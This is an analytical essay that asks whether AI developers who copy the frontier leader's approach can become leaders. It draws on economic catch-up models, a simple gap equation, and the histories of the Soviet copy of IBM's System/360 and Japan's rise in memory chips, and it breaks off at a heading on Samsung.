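# Following the Frontier in AI: Whether Copying the Leader's Approach Can Produce Leadership

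## What followers copy, and what economists expect of them

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a larger number soon build similar ones using the same approach. In September 2024, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. By the end of January 2025, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek also had reasoning models. A follower is a developer that adopts an approach after another has shown that it works, and its lag is the time it needs to match what the leader could already do.

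People disagree about whether a follower can become the leader by copying. Some hold that whoever copies the leader stays behind for good, and can profit from copying only by selling a cheaper version of somebody else's invention. Others reply that many industrial leaders began as imitators, and that a newcomer has little choice but to begin that way. The answer affects whether a laboratory should spend its money reproducing the leader's latest result or looking for something different, and how long a country with a lead can expect to keep it.

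Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text from what came before, well enough to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. To train a model, the developer runs it over huge amounts of text or practice problems and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. Compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments, training and serving users. All three run on the same chips, so a company short of compute has to choose between them.

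### Three kinds of success

Much of the disagreement over copying comes from conflating three outcomes that different developers can achieve. A developer leads in capability when its best system is at the frontier, the highest capability anyone has publicly shown at that date. It originates an approach if it is the first to make it work. It succeeds commercially if people pay for its products, whether or not they are the best or the first of their kind.

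Scholars of international politics have objected to a similar confusion. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) argue that writers on technology mistake being ahead for leadership, and imitating or buying a product for a form of allegiance. They are interested in who sets the rules and standards that other countries accept, which is not the question here, but their cases clearly distinguish the outcomes. In the nineteenth century, German chemists made the breakthroughs in synthetic dyes and pharmaceuticals, using batch production that relied on highly trained people. But the United States turned chemical engineering into a discipline and came to lead the industry. Toyota and other Japanese firms studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery to reproduce it, then surpassed the Americans by continuously improving what they had copied.

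The measure of AI capability used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score. The scale is set by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126, 24 points below GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The scores are estimates, often with a margin of two or three points on either side, so a one-point lead means little.

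Even with that margin, the index shows only a loose link between originating an approach and leading. OpenAI originated reasoning models. A little over six months later, on 31 March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, above the 142.7 of OpenAI's best model, though the margins of the two estimates overlap. OpenAI retook the lead sixteen days later with o3. Google took the top place again that November and Anthropic took it in June 2026, both with reasoning models, which OpenAI had shown could work.

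### What there is to copy

A follower can draw on the leader's work in at least five ways.

- It learns that something works. Before a success, a laboratory has to spread its effort over many ideas, most of which will fail; afterwards its rivals can drop most of them. Secrecy offers little protection here, because the leader gives the fact away by releasing the product.
- It reads published methods, in papers, technical reports and code. These range from a full recipe to a few hints.
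- It downloads open weights. Some developers let anyone have their model's trained parameters, and a follower can then build on a finished model without paying for the original training. The data and the training procedure do not come with the weights unless the developer publishes those too.
- It hires the leader's staff, or merely talks to them. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, the economist Eric von Hippel documented how know-how about steelmaking passed informally between competing minimills.
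- It collects a model's outputs and trains another model on them, a technique called distillation. This requires only access to the leader's product.

Economists call such knowledge a spillover when rivals get it without paying for the research behind it. Weights and outputs give a follower what a finished model can already do, while methods and experienced people also help it build the next one, but none of these provides compute.

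### Why it can help to be behind

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic case for the follower in 1962, when he argued that backwardness has advantages. A country far behind the leaders can adopt techniques that they had to invent, so it can grow faster than they did.

In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) model firms that spend money on adopting technology from the world frontier. Each unit of effort yields more the further behind their country is. It also yields more when the country has greater absorptive capacity, the ability to take in outside knowledge and build on it, which depends on education, management and other factors. In the model, every country grows at the frontier's rate in the long run. If a country grows more slowly, its gap widens and adoption becomes easier until its growth picks up; if it grows faster,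 it uses up the easy gains and slows down. Absorptive capacity determines how far behind the frontier the country stays. In the simplest version of their formula, a country with twice the absorptive capacity ends up with twice the level of technology, as a share of the frontier's.

So Gerschenkron's advantage gives a follower a burst of fast growth, after which its position relative to the leader stays fixed. A follower that improves its schools or its managers gets another burst and ends up closer to the leader, but still behind. The three economists also consider a country so far behind that it can hardly absorb anything. Such a country may keep falling further behind.

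*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) starts from the fact that countries have repeatedly overtaken the economic leader. In 1700, income per head was $440 in the Netherlands and $288 in Britain, at 1970 US prices. By 1820 Britain was ahead, with $454 to the Netherlands' $400. Britain still led the United States by $972 to $764 in 1870, but by 1950 it trailed by $2,094 to $3,211.

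Their explanation rests on two kinds of technical change. Most of the time, methods improve gradually through practice. The resulting know-how spreads within a country but not easily between countries, so the country that produces the most learns the most and its lead grows. Occasionally a new technology arrives that will eventually be far better than the old one, but is worse at first than the old one used by experienced workers. Firms in the leading country have no reason to switch, since they pay high wages and would lose money on the immature method. Even a firm that foresaw the outcome would do better to wait, because in this model firms learn from the experience of the whole national industry, and no firm gains much by going first. The lagging country has lower wages and little expertise in the old method. Its firms adopt the new method, improve quickly while the leader's old method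 barely improves, and pass the leader. In the eighteenth century, for example, the Dutch were established in shipping, banking and trade, and left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

This works only if the wage gap is large, the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology helps little with the new one, and the new one has much more room to improve.

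This is a weaker argument for copying than it may appear. The overtaking country gets ahead by doing something the leader has declined to do, so the theory favors followers who depart from the leader's approach. The theory's conditions also fit recent AI poorly. Developers make reasoning models by further training language models, so a company with a strong language model starts with an advantage. AI laboratories also keep much of what they learn inside the company, so they have a reason to accept early losses on a new method, unlike the firms in the theory. Brezis and her colleagues distinguish their mechanism from an older one about single firms, in which a monopolist may try less hard to innovate than a challenger because its new products would replace ones that already earn it money. Economists found that this holds when the result of research is uncertain, but that under complete certainty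 the monopolist would still innovate first.

Keun Lee, an economist who studied how South Korean industries caught up, distinguishes three strategies for latecomers. A latecomer may follow the leader's path, going through the same stages in less time. It may stay on that path but skip a generation of technology. Or it may create a new path by choosing a technology that the leaders have not adopted, as Korean firms did with the CDMA standard for mobile phones when most of the world's networks were moving to a different one. In AI, a laboratory that trains a larger language model by a published recipe is following a path. One that enters the field late and goes straight to reasoning models has skipped a stage, and one that bets on something other than language models is trying to create a path. Gerschenkron's advantage belongs mainly to followers on an existing path, while Brezis and her colleagues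 describe what can happen when a new technology opens a different one.

### What copying costs

Economists long assumed that imitation was cheap but did not measure its cost. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study in 1981. As Mansfield recounted in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they obtained figures from major firms in the northeastern United States on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm supplied a detailed estimate of what imitation would take. The researchers counted every cost of legally developing and introducing the copy, from applied research through the prototype and the factory to the start of marketing. They measured the time from the start of the imitator's research to the launch.

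On average, a copy cost about 65 percent as much to develop as the original and took about 70 percent as long. At that rate, if a product took ten months to develop and an imitator began work the day it went on sale, the copy would reach the market about seven months later.

The cost ratio varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitation cost as much as innovation or more, often because the innovator knew more about the field from long, specialized experience that patents do not disclose and outsiders could not easily obtain. The reason was seldom that the copy was better. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, explained much of the variation by the share of the innovator's costs spent on research and by whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval.

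Patents did surprisingly little to prevent imitation. Rivals had imitated about 60 percent of the patented innovations within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, and by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor could otherwise work out cheaply. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose essential information it was keeping secret.

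The 65 percent figure describes products from around the 1970s and should not be applied to language models, but the same types of savings and costs do apply. An imitator saves on research and dead ends, but it still has to buy its own plant, which for an AI developer means compute, and acquire the know-how that the leader never wrote down.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the best-known account of how firms develop absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued in 1990 that this ability depends on what a firm already knows about the subject, and that much of that knowledge is a by-product of its own research. A company that cuts its research to rely on other people's results therefore becomes worse at using those results. On this account, a company that did no research could not imitate for long.

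### The trap near the frontier

Even followers who copy well may stop short of the frontier. In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) ask why some countries catch up most of the way and others stall. In their model, a country advances by imitation, which draws on the level of technology at the world frontier, and by innovation, which builds on the country's own level. The same imitation effort therefore adds five times as many percentage points to growth in a country at a fifth of the frontier's level as in one at the frontier. As the gap closes, more of a country's growth has to come from innovation.

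Imitation and innovation call for different institutions. Imitation takes large investments, which established firms can finance from retained earnings where credit is scarce. It therefore makes sense for a poor country to protect such firms and keep their managers in place, even though this weakens competition. Innovation depends more on the quality of the people in charge, so a country near the frontier does better to let weak firms fail and replace managers who turn out to lack ability. A country may switch too early, while some protection would still have helped it. It may also fail to switch at all, and so never reach the frontier, because the firms that gained from the old policies have the money to lobby for keeping them.

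Zilibotti (2017), in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*, compared this with how economies had grown. Among those he plotted, South Korea and Taiwan kept converging on American income for forty years or more, while Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand slowed down. He put the danger zone for a slowdown at 25 to 30 percent of frontier income. China's income per head was 27 percent of America's in 2016. The country spent about the same share of national income on research as the European Union, but Zilibotti suspected that much of the money was going to the wrong firms.

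The theory is about countries and credit markets over decades, so applying it to AI developers takes some care. The parallel would be a laboratory that hires and rewards people for reproducing results quickly, and has nobody who can do original work once there is little left to reproduce. That seems a real risk, but a company can change its staff and plans much faster than a country can change its banks and competition law, so it may find the trap easier to escape. The argument is consistent with copying early on, as long as the company doesn't organize everything around copying and become unable to stop.

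### A simple model of catching up

One equation captures a good part of all this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a version of it to study what happens when a leading country holds back its AI development, but it serves just as well for a leader at full speed. Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower, in ECI points. The leader's progress widens the gap at g points a year. The follower's own research narrows it at r points a year. Spillovers narrow it further, and they do so in proportion to its size, since a follower far behind has more to learn. Write δ for the catch-up rate, the share of the gap that spillovers close per year. Then

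change in G per year = g − r − δG.

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when

G = (g − r)/δ.

The gap shrinks when it is larger than this and grows when it is smaller. The lag in time is the gap divided by the leader's speed, G/g, because that is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

Take a follower that does no research of its own, so r = 0, and let the leader advance at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. Set δ at 12/7 a year, which means that spillovers close the gap at a rate of one seventh a month. The gap settles at 14 ÷ (12/7), or about 8 points, and the lag at 7 months, roughly the distance by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. (The actual gap moves in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. On Epoch AI's figures it was about 11 points in late April 2026, 8 on 19 May and 5 in the middle of July.)

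In the model, spillovers initially let a newcomer that starts 30 points behind advance at more than 50 points a year, over three times the leader's pace. After one year it is about 12 points behind. This is Gerschenkron's burst of growth. The newcomer's progress slows as the gap closes, and it settles 8 points behind the leader, although an observer extrapolating from the first year would have expected it to take the lead before the end of the second.

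If the leader doubles its speed to 28 points a year, the gap also doubles, to about 16 points, but the lag is still 7 months, because the lag is 1/δ when r = 0. This follower is therefore losing ground if the distance is measured in points, but not if it is measured in months.

A pure imitator (r = 0) never overtakes the leader, because all its progress comes from the term δG, which vanishes as G approaches zero. Even if the leader stopped advancing, the imitator would only gradually approach the leader's level. A follower that does some research of its own, but less than the leader, also stays behind, though by a smaller gap. At r = 7, the gap is 4 points and the lag is three and a half months.

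Once r exceeds g, the resting gap (g − r)/δ is negative, so the follower draws level in finite time and goes ahead. A follower that starts 8 points back, with r = 16 against the leader's 14, catches up in a little under 15 months. Spillovers close most of the gap, and the follower's small edge in research takes it past the leader. If the old leader then learns from the new one at the same rate δ, the new lead settles at just over one point, which is within the error of the index. When everyone copies everyone else, the lead should change hands often and stay small.

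The r in this equation covers any improvement the follower makes by its own efforts, whether or not it involves a new approach. Toyota's refinements to a borrowed production system would count, and so would a better way of training a standard language model. A developer can therefore copy the leader's approach in full and still have r above g. In the model, a follower stays behind because it does less research of its own than the leader or gets less out of that research, not because it copied the leader's approach.

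### Where the model breaks

The equation treats δ as a constant, and there are two good reasons to doubt that it is one.

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the catch-up rate δ depends on r, the follower's own research. If, for illustration, δ is proportional to r and equals 12/7 when r is 3.5 points a year, the gap is about 6 points. Halving the research budget, so that r falls to 1.75, then widens the gap to 14 points, rather than the 7 expected with a constant δ, because the follower also loses half its ability to learn from the leader. At r = 0 the follower learns nothing and the gap grows without limit, so the worked example's pure imitator, which stays seven months behind forever, may be impossible.

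Compute affects both terms. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute a developer puts into it, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. A follower with equal skill but a quarter of the leader's research compute would then have r at half of g when the two are equally capable, and could overtake only by using its compute much more efficiently. Gan also assumes that compute does not affect δ, which probably understates the follower's disadvantage. A follower has to run the training to use a published method, and if the leader's latest result took more chips than the follower owns, it can learn the method without gaining the capability. If such a shortage halved δ, the lag of a pure imitator would double from 7 months to 14.

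It is also hard to infer the model's parameters from the evidence, because different kinds of follower can have the same lag. The lag equals (1 − r/g)/δ, so a lag of seven months fits both a follower that does no research and absorbs quickly (r = 0, δ = 12/7) and one that makes half of the leader's progress by its own work and absorbs half as fast (r = 7, δ = 6/7). The two look the same from outside, but if the leader stopped publishing and shut off every other channel, the first would stop advancing and the second would continue at 7 points a year.

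## The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union stopped developing most of its own general-purpose computers and began building machines compatible with the American IBM System/360. Five East European allies joined the program, which lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Its computers were about seven years behind IBM's at the start and further behind at the end. Critics hold that copying caused this, because it dispersed the engineers who might have designed something better. Defenders answer that any design would have fallen behind, given the country's chips and economic system.

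IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964 and began delivering it in 1965. *IBM System/360* describes it as the first family of computers to cover the complete range of uses, small and large, commercial and scientific. The models differed in size and speed but shared an architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. A customer could therefore move to a bigger model and keep using the same programs.

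### What the Soviet Union already had

The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the IBM-compatible machines from 1977 to 1990, reports that by the mid-1960s 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than thirty plants were making them. The best Soviet computer, the BESM-6, was mainly a machine for scientists. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow developed it, and it passed its state tests in 1967. It ran at about a million operations a second, roughly half the speed of the CDC 6600, a leading American supercomputer.

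These computers could not share programs or equipment. The BESM-6 used six bits for a character and the Minsk-32 seven. *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), a CIA assessment, reports that users also altered their machines so much that even two of the same model might be incompatible. Bashir Rameev, an engineer in Penza, had designed a partly compatible family, the Ural-11, -14 and -16, but its fastest model performed only 100,000 operations a second. Software was also scarce. In 1969 A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the state commission on computing, reported that the country's stock of software matched the American stock of about 1960.

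The state plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers named Ryad ("row"), with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. Lebedev's institute had the first chance to design it but showed little interest. Lebedev saw no advantage in compatibility between large and small machines, because he expected them to handle different kinds of problems. The ministry gave the job to another Moscow design bureau.

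### Why they chose IBM

In January 1967 Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended the System/360 architecture for the new computers so that they could run IBM's software. V. K. Levin, who led the design work, had six months to produce a plan. In the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, he recalls that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a complete set of system software, the operating systems and programming tools that other programs depend on. Copying IBM's would provide one immediately. The design also looked safe, since several large Western companies had chosen nearly the same approach and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. Soviet mathematicians found that System/360 programs used between a third and two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the Soviet BESM-6 or Vesna. A common standard would also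 make Eastern Europe less dependent on Western suppliers.

The allies adopted the IBM architecture in January 1969 and named the family the Unified System, or ES. That autumn Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to a computer made by ICL in Britain or Siemens in Germany. Both companies built machines similar to IBM's under license from the American firm RCA. They were willing to help, while an American embargo prevented IBM from doing so. His opponents replied that much of the work was already done and that IBM had better software, which they could get despite the embargo. In December the government decided to stay with the IBM architecture, and Rameev left the project.

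Rameev was also proposing to follow a foreign design, so this quarrel was not a choice between copying and original work. For that reason, Levin thought the historian Boris Malinovsky had made too much of it. If the Soviet Union had a chance to create its own computer family, it was in 1966 and 1967, and accounts of those years conflict. Przhijalkovskiy wrote that no one presented the commission with an alternative. But *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), a study based on declassified archives, found that leading scientists had proposed other options, which the authorities ignored. The same archives show that by 1967 the leadership had accepted that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap with the advanced countries was growing.

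### Copying without IBM's help

The Soviet Union secretly acquired some System/360 computers in the second half of the 1960s, according to the CIA. Levin's institute sent programmers to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM machine there, and started up its own, bought second-hand, in 1971. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) compared the Ryad and IBM families and concluded that documents had been more useful than hardware.

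Soviet engineers copied the architecture but had to design most of its implementation themselves. In many System/360 models, each instruction triggered a stored sequence of elementary steps, called a microprogram. IBM had written its microprograms for its own circuits, so they were practically useless on Soviet circuits that ran at different speeds. The designers of the smallest model, the ES-1020, may have tried to use them anyway, which the CIA thought could explain why the first machines failed. They eventually wrote new microprograms that had the same effect as IBM's instructions.

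The Soviets copied their chips from another American company, Texas Instruments. The first published diagrams of the Soviet Series 155 circuits were identical to the American ones, but the plants ran into production problems, and later versions needed an extra transistor to reach a comparable speed. The CIA judged from this that Soviet chip-making was five to seven years behind.

The designers of the larger ES-1050 took more risks. They mounted its chips on boards with twelve layers of wiring, when American designers typically used no more than four for the same number of similar components. Western journals had praised such boards, and the Soviet engineers may not have known that American engineers had since become less enthusiastic about them because so many came out defective. The ES-1050's designers also chose circuits that ran extremely hot. Some of the machines barely worked, or did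 not work at all, for long periods after installation.

Even the software, the main reason for copying, was slow to arrive. Western experts estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. This was slow for an imitator, since the average copy in Mansfield's study took less time to develop than its original. The programmers had to account for many small differences in hardware, and found the work tedious. They left the commands in English, so some operators had to keep a dictionary at hand.

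East Germany got closest to the original. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart, measured it and analyzed the circuits, and they needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach a production prototype. The ES-1040 was reliable and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. It was also somewhat faster than its nearest IBM equivalent, the System/360 Model 50, but it came years later.

The ES machines were due in 1970 but reached production in late 1972. A senior planning official had suggested that 12,000 to 15,000 would be available in the five years to 1975, but the Soviet Union and its allies built about 1,700. Chips were scarce until 1974, and the military had first choice of the good ones. The computers had about a quarter of the planned memory. The ES-1030 ran at 60,000 to 70,000 operations a second instead of the planned 100,000.

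### How far behind

Przhijalkovskiy's history and the two CIA reports contain enough dates to estimate the lag for each generation. Speeds are in thousands of operations per second.

| ES model | Speed | Date | IBM counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 15–17 | In production 1972 | System/360 Models 30 and 40, 1965 | 7 years |
| ES-1030 | 60–70 | In production 1972 | System/360 Models 30 and 40, 1965 | 7 years |
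| ES-1050 | 500 | 20 built by the end of 1975 | System/360 Model 65, 1965 | Up to 10 years |
| ES-1035 | 160 | Design complete 1977 | System/370, 1970–71 | 6–7 years |
| ES-1060 | 1,050 | Design complete 1977 | System/370, 1970–71 | 6–7 years |
| ES-1066 | 5,500 | Design complete 1984 | Still the System/370, 1970–71 | 13–14 years |

The figures for the second generation, the ES-1035 and ES-1060, understate the lag because they refer to finished designs. Customers were receiving second-generation machines in late 1979, eight or nine years after IBM's, and without working virtual memory, the most important new feature of the System/370. (Virtual memory lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory.) The last figure, for the ES-1066, overstates the lag. The ES-1066 was far faster than the earlier ES models and had newer software, so it trailed by 13 or 14 years only in its architecture.

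The lag in the later years is clearer from the components. From 1976, Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan built IBM-compatible computers from gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of logic gates that the manufacturer wires differently for each purpose. Soviet designers planned half of their third generation around gate arrays but could not get them. They tested their first computer with gate arrays, the ES-1087, in 1988, a lag of 12 years, and the plant chosen to make it refused. By 1984 IBM had also extended its architecture so that programs could use more memory. The only ES machine with this extension, the ES-1181, appeared in 1995, and its makers built only one.

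In 1980 the CIA predicted that the lag would grow, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. This was about right for architecture. More than three quarters of the ES machines that Soviet and Bulgarian plants built between 1986 and 1990 were third-generation models based on the System/370.

In Gan's model, a pure imitator that stays 7 years behind has a catch-up rate of about 14 percent a year, and one that stays 13 years behind has a rate of about 8 percent. So either the Soviet Union had become worse at absorbing IBM's advances, or its own research had shrunk relative to IBM's. Critics of copying would expect both, since engineers who stop designing lose the ability to understand other people's designs. Defenders would say the engineers understood the designs well enough, but the chip plants could not make the parts.

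### The case against copying

The BESM-6 is the critics' best evidence. The 1967 plan called for the computer that became the ES-1050 to match the BESM-6 in speed, so the most powerful first-generation copy was no faster than a Soviet machine in production since 1968. The BESM-6 was also made from Soviet parts. Anne Fitzpatrick, the editor of Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), writes in her introduction that Soviet designers of the 1950s and 1960s made up for missing components with unusual architectures and better algorithms. Engineers who had to reproduce IBM's architecture had much less freedom to do that.

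Existing teams and product lines disappeared. The Moscow institute behind the M-20 and M-220 computers became part of the ES organization in 1968. The Minsk plant, which had made the country's most common computers, phased out its own Minsk-32 by the end of 1975 to make ES machines. Rameev spent the next twenty years in administration. The programmers who adapted IBM's operating systems added no significant improvements, and the CIA thought they did not deeply understand why IBM had built them that way. This looks like the trap economists describe, in which a follower organizes itself around imitation and cannot stop imitating.

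But copying IBM damaged less of Soviet computing than critics suggest. Lebedev's institute stayed out of the program. Production of the BESM-6 continued into the 1980s and reached 454 machines, and the institute went on to design the Elbrus supercomputers, which were unrelated to IBM's designs. In 1975 the ES machines made up only 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production. Much of the rest consisted of special-purpose military and industrial computers, though some of those were also copies.

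### The case for other causes

The Soviet computer industry was behind before it began copying the System/360. Fitzpatrick considers the early Soviet designs original but writes that the industry always trailed those of the United States and Europe. If Dorodnitsyn was right, Soviet software was already nine years behind in 1969, before anyone had built an ES computer.

Western companies also copied the System/360 and did well. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) points out that its modular design and well-documented standards made it easy to clone, and that firms such as Amdahl sold clones for less than IBM charged. Amdahl and Fujitsu also used gate arrays before IBM did. They were much better placed than the Soviet designers because they could get better chips and Gene Amdahl had been a principal architect of the System/360. Still, they show that a company could improve on IBM's machines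 while staying compatible with them.

Przhijalkovskiy drew a similar lesson from a Polish computer, the ES-1032. It had the same architecture as the other ES machines, but its designers in Wrocław used chips from Texas Instruments. It ran at 180,000 operations a second, and its processor, memory and channels fitted in one cabinet. The Soviet ES-1033, which followed two years later, ran at 200,000 but needed three cabinets and nearly twice the power. His conclusion that components made the difference is persuasive, although the Polish team had also used better circuit boards and a newer type of memory, in breach of the program's rules. The comparison does not show how a different architecture would have performed with Soviet chips.

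Central planning made the shortage of components worse. The electronics plants resisted making gate arrays because they could earn nothing from producing several hundred types in small batches. The Ministry of Defense, which supervised the designs, bought no more than a fifth of the computers but insisted that all of them withstand heavy shocks, which made them heavier and more expensive.

A different architecture would not have solved the problems in how Soviet computers were made and used. Levin, who defended the choice of IBM, admitted that the organizations that developed, produced and used the computers were too disconnected from one another. The CIA found that Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, when Western users needed 16 to 18 to justify the expense, and that a Soviet computer took two and a half to three times as many people to operate as a Western one.

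Levin and Przhijalkovskiy had an interest in blaming the chips, since they had led the program. The CIA had no such interest, and its analysts also blamed components and poor support for users, while arguing that compatibility with IBM would lengthen the lag. These explanations can both be true. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claims that copying created the lag and that followers of IBM were bound to fall further behind. It does not show whether Soviet engineers could have stayed closer with a design of their own. The closest test is the Elbrus, an original design from the same industry. According to Przhijalkovskiy, it was also delayed, but the comparison is limited because he ran a competing program and a supercomputer has few customers.

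An original family would also have lacked IBM's software. By Przhijalkovskiy's count, Soviet and Bulgarian plants eventually built 16,919 ES computers, more than four times the number of Minsk machines, which had previously been the most common. ES users could run programs written for most of the large computers in the West. The Soviet Union never put the same money, people and share of the chip supply into a compatible family of its own design, so nobody knows whether one would have served users better.

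## Memory chips: how Japan and then South Korea overtook the firms they copied

American companies invented DRAM, the standard type of memory chip in computers, and dominated the market for it in the 1970s. Japanese companies copied the technology and overtook the Americans around 1980. Samsung of South Korea then learned from both and became the world's largest producer in 1992. All of these companies made the same kind of chip, so a follower can evidently take the lead while using the leader's approach. But some features of memory chips made this easier than it would be in most industries.

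### A predictable target

DRAM (dynamic random access memory) holds the data a computer is working on. Each cell stores one bit, a one or a zero, as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Intel began selling DRAM in 1970, and its first chips held about a thousand bits (1K). Later generations held 4K, 16K, 64K, 256K and then 1M (about a million bits). Each held four times as much as the one before, and a new one arrived every three or four years (Shin, 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*).

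A company that was behind therefore knew what it would have to sell in three years and in six. Suppose that a new chip takes three years to develop and that generations are three years apart. A follower that waits for the leader's 16K chip before copying it will finish just as the leader releases a 64K chip, and will always be one generation behind. But the follower can know that it should build a 64K chip without seeing one. If it starts when the leader does and works as fast, they will finish at the same time.

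The Soviet engineers who copied the System/360 wanted to run IBM's software, so they had to wait for IBM to settle what its next machine would do. Memory chip makers did not face this constraint, because chips from different makers were interchangeable and customers chose them on price and quality. Every maker, including the leader, also needed new factory equipment for each generation. The lead kept changing even among the American firms. In a passage that Commoncog reproduces, Andrew Grove of Intel recalled an analyst who scored the business like a boxing match, with one round going to Intel, the next to Mostek and the next to Texas Instruments.

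### Japan and the VLSI project

Japan's large electronics companies began work on DRAM in 1972, after seeing Intel's 1K chip. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2012) reports that they had finished developing a 4K chip by 1974 and a 16K chip by 1976. They were still behind, because the Americans moved on to the next generation whenever the Japanese came close to matching the current one. Dataquest (1977), a market research firm, estimated that from 1973 to 1975 American companies had 91 to 93 percent of the market for MOS memory, which includes DRAM, and Japanese companies had 5 to 7 percent.

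In 1974 reports reached Japan that IBM was planning a new computer for about 1980, with memory chips of around 1M. Okuyama calculates in *半導体の歴史* (a history of semiconductors) that the Japanese, at three years per generation, would have gone through 16K, 64K and 256K and reached 1M in 1988, about eight years after IBM.

The government and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) responded with the VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, the packing of huge numbers of components onto one chip. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) puts the budget at about 70 billion yen ($288 million), including about 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. The ruling party wanted a joint laboratory, but the companies disliked the idea and took half a year to agree on its location. About 100 researchers eventually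 worked there. They kept to basic problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and improving the crystals, and left out anything close to product design, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

The project's researchers built machines that used beams of electrons to draw lines a micrometer wide or less, and the project led to more than 1,000 patent applications. Yasuo Tarui, who managed the joint laboratory, said that Japanese chip technology had caught up with IBM's. The project had expected the industry to need electron beams in the 1980s, but Sigurdson (2004) points out in *VLSI Revisited* that it did not, because engineers kept finding ways to draw finer lines with light. Some company insiders told him that only the makers of manufacturing equipment had benefited. Those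 makers did gain ground, since imports fell from 70 or 80 percent of Japan's equipment market to about 50 percent by 1980.

The companies had finished their research on the 16K chip by the year the project began, so the project can't have been essential to developing the product with which they first overtook the Americans. Shin thinks it mattered mainly because it pointed the companies toward the next generation and toward manufacturing methods, which seems about right. The companies now developed 16K and 64K chips in parallel instead of chasing the current American chip, and they had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

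### Better factories

By then Japanese firms were also better at making the chips. A factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of them that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so raising the yield from 30 to 60 percent halves the cost of each working chip. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. The best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's, and the Japanese chips were cheaper.

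Japanese firms gained part of their advantage by taking risks with new equipment. In the late 1970s the industry was moving from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which have nearly three times the area but made it harder to keep quality stable. The Japanese firms switched early, while the American leaders were more cautious. From 1973 to 1978 the Japanese also spent 17.8 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12 percent for American producers, who had cut back after the 1973 oil shock. NEC, Hitachi and the others made many products besides chips and could use profits from those products to pay for new chip factories. Most of their American rivals sold little besides chips and had to cut spending whenever chip sales fell.

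The Japanese firms also developed technology of their own. In 1974 Kiyoo Ito of Hitachi invented an arrangement of memory cells that reduced electrical noise. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan counts it among the advances that began to put Japanese technology ahead.

Makimoto, a Hitachi veteran, recalls that *Fortune* reported Japanese companies had 69.5 percent of the market for 64K chips in 1981, with Hitachi alone at 40 percent. *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, puts the Japanese share of all DRAM at 80 percent in 1987. Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel's share dropped from over 80 percent in the 1970s to 2 or 3 percent by 1984.

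On 10 October 1985, Intel told its staff that it was leaving the DRAM business, which it had created. Burgelman's *Fading Memories* describes how the company had been shifting factory capacity from memory to processors before its official strategy changed. Intel lost $173 million in 1986 but could rely on its profitable, growing processor business.

### Samsung enters

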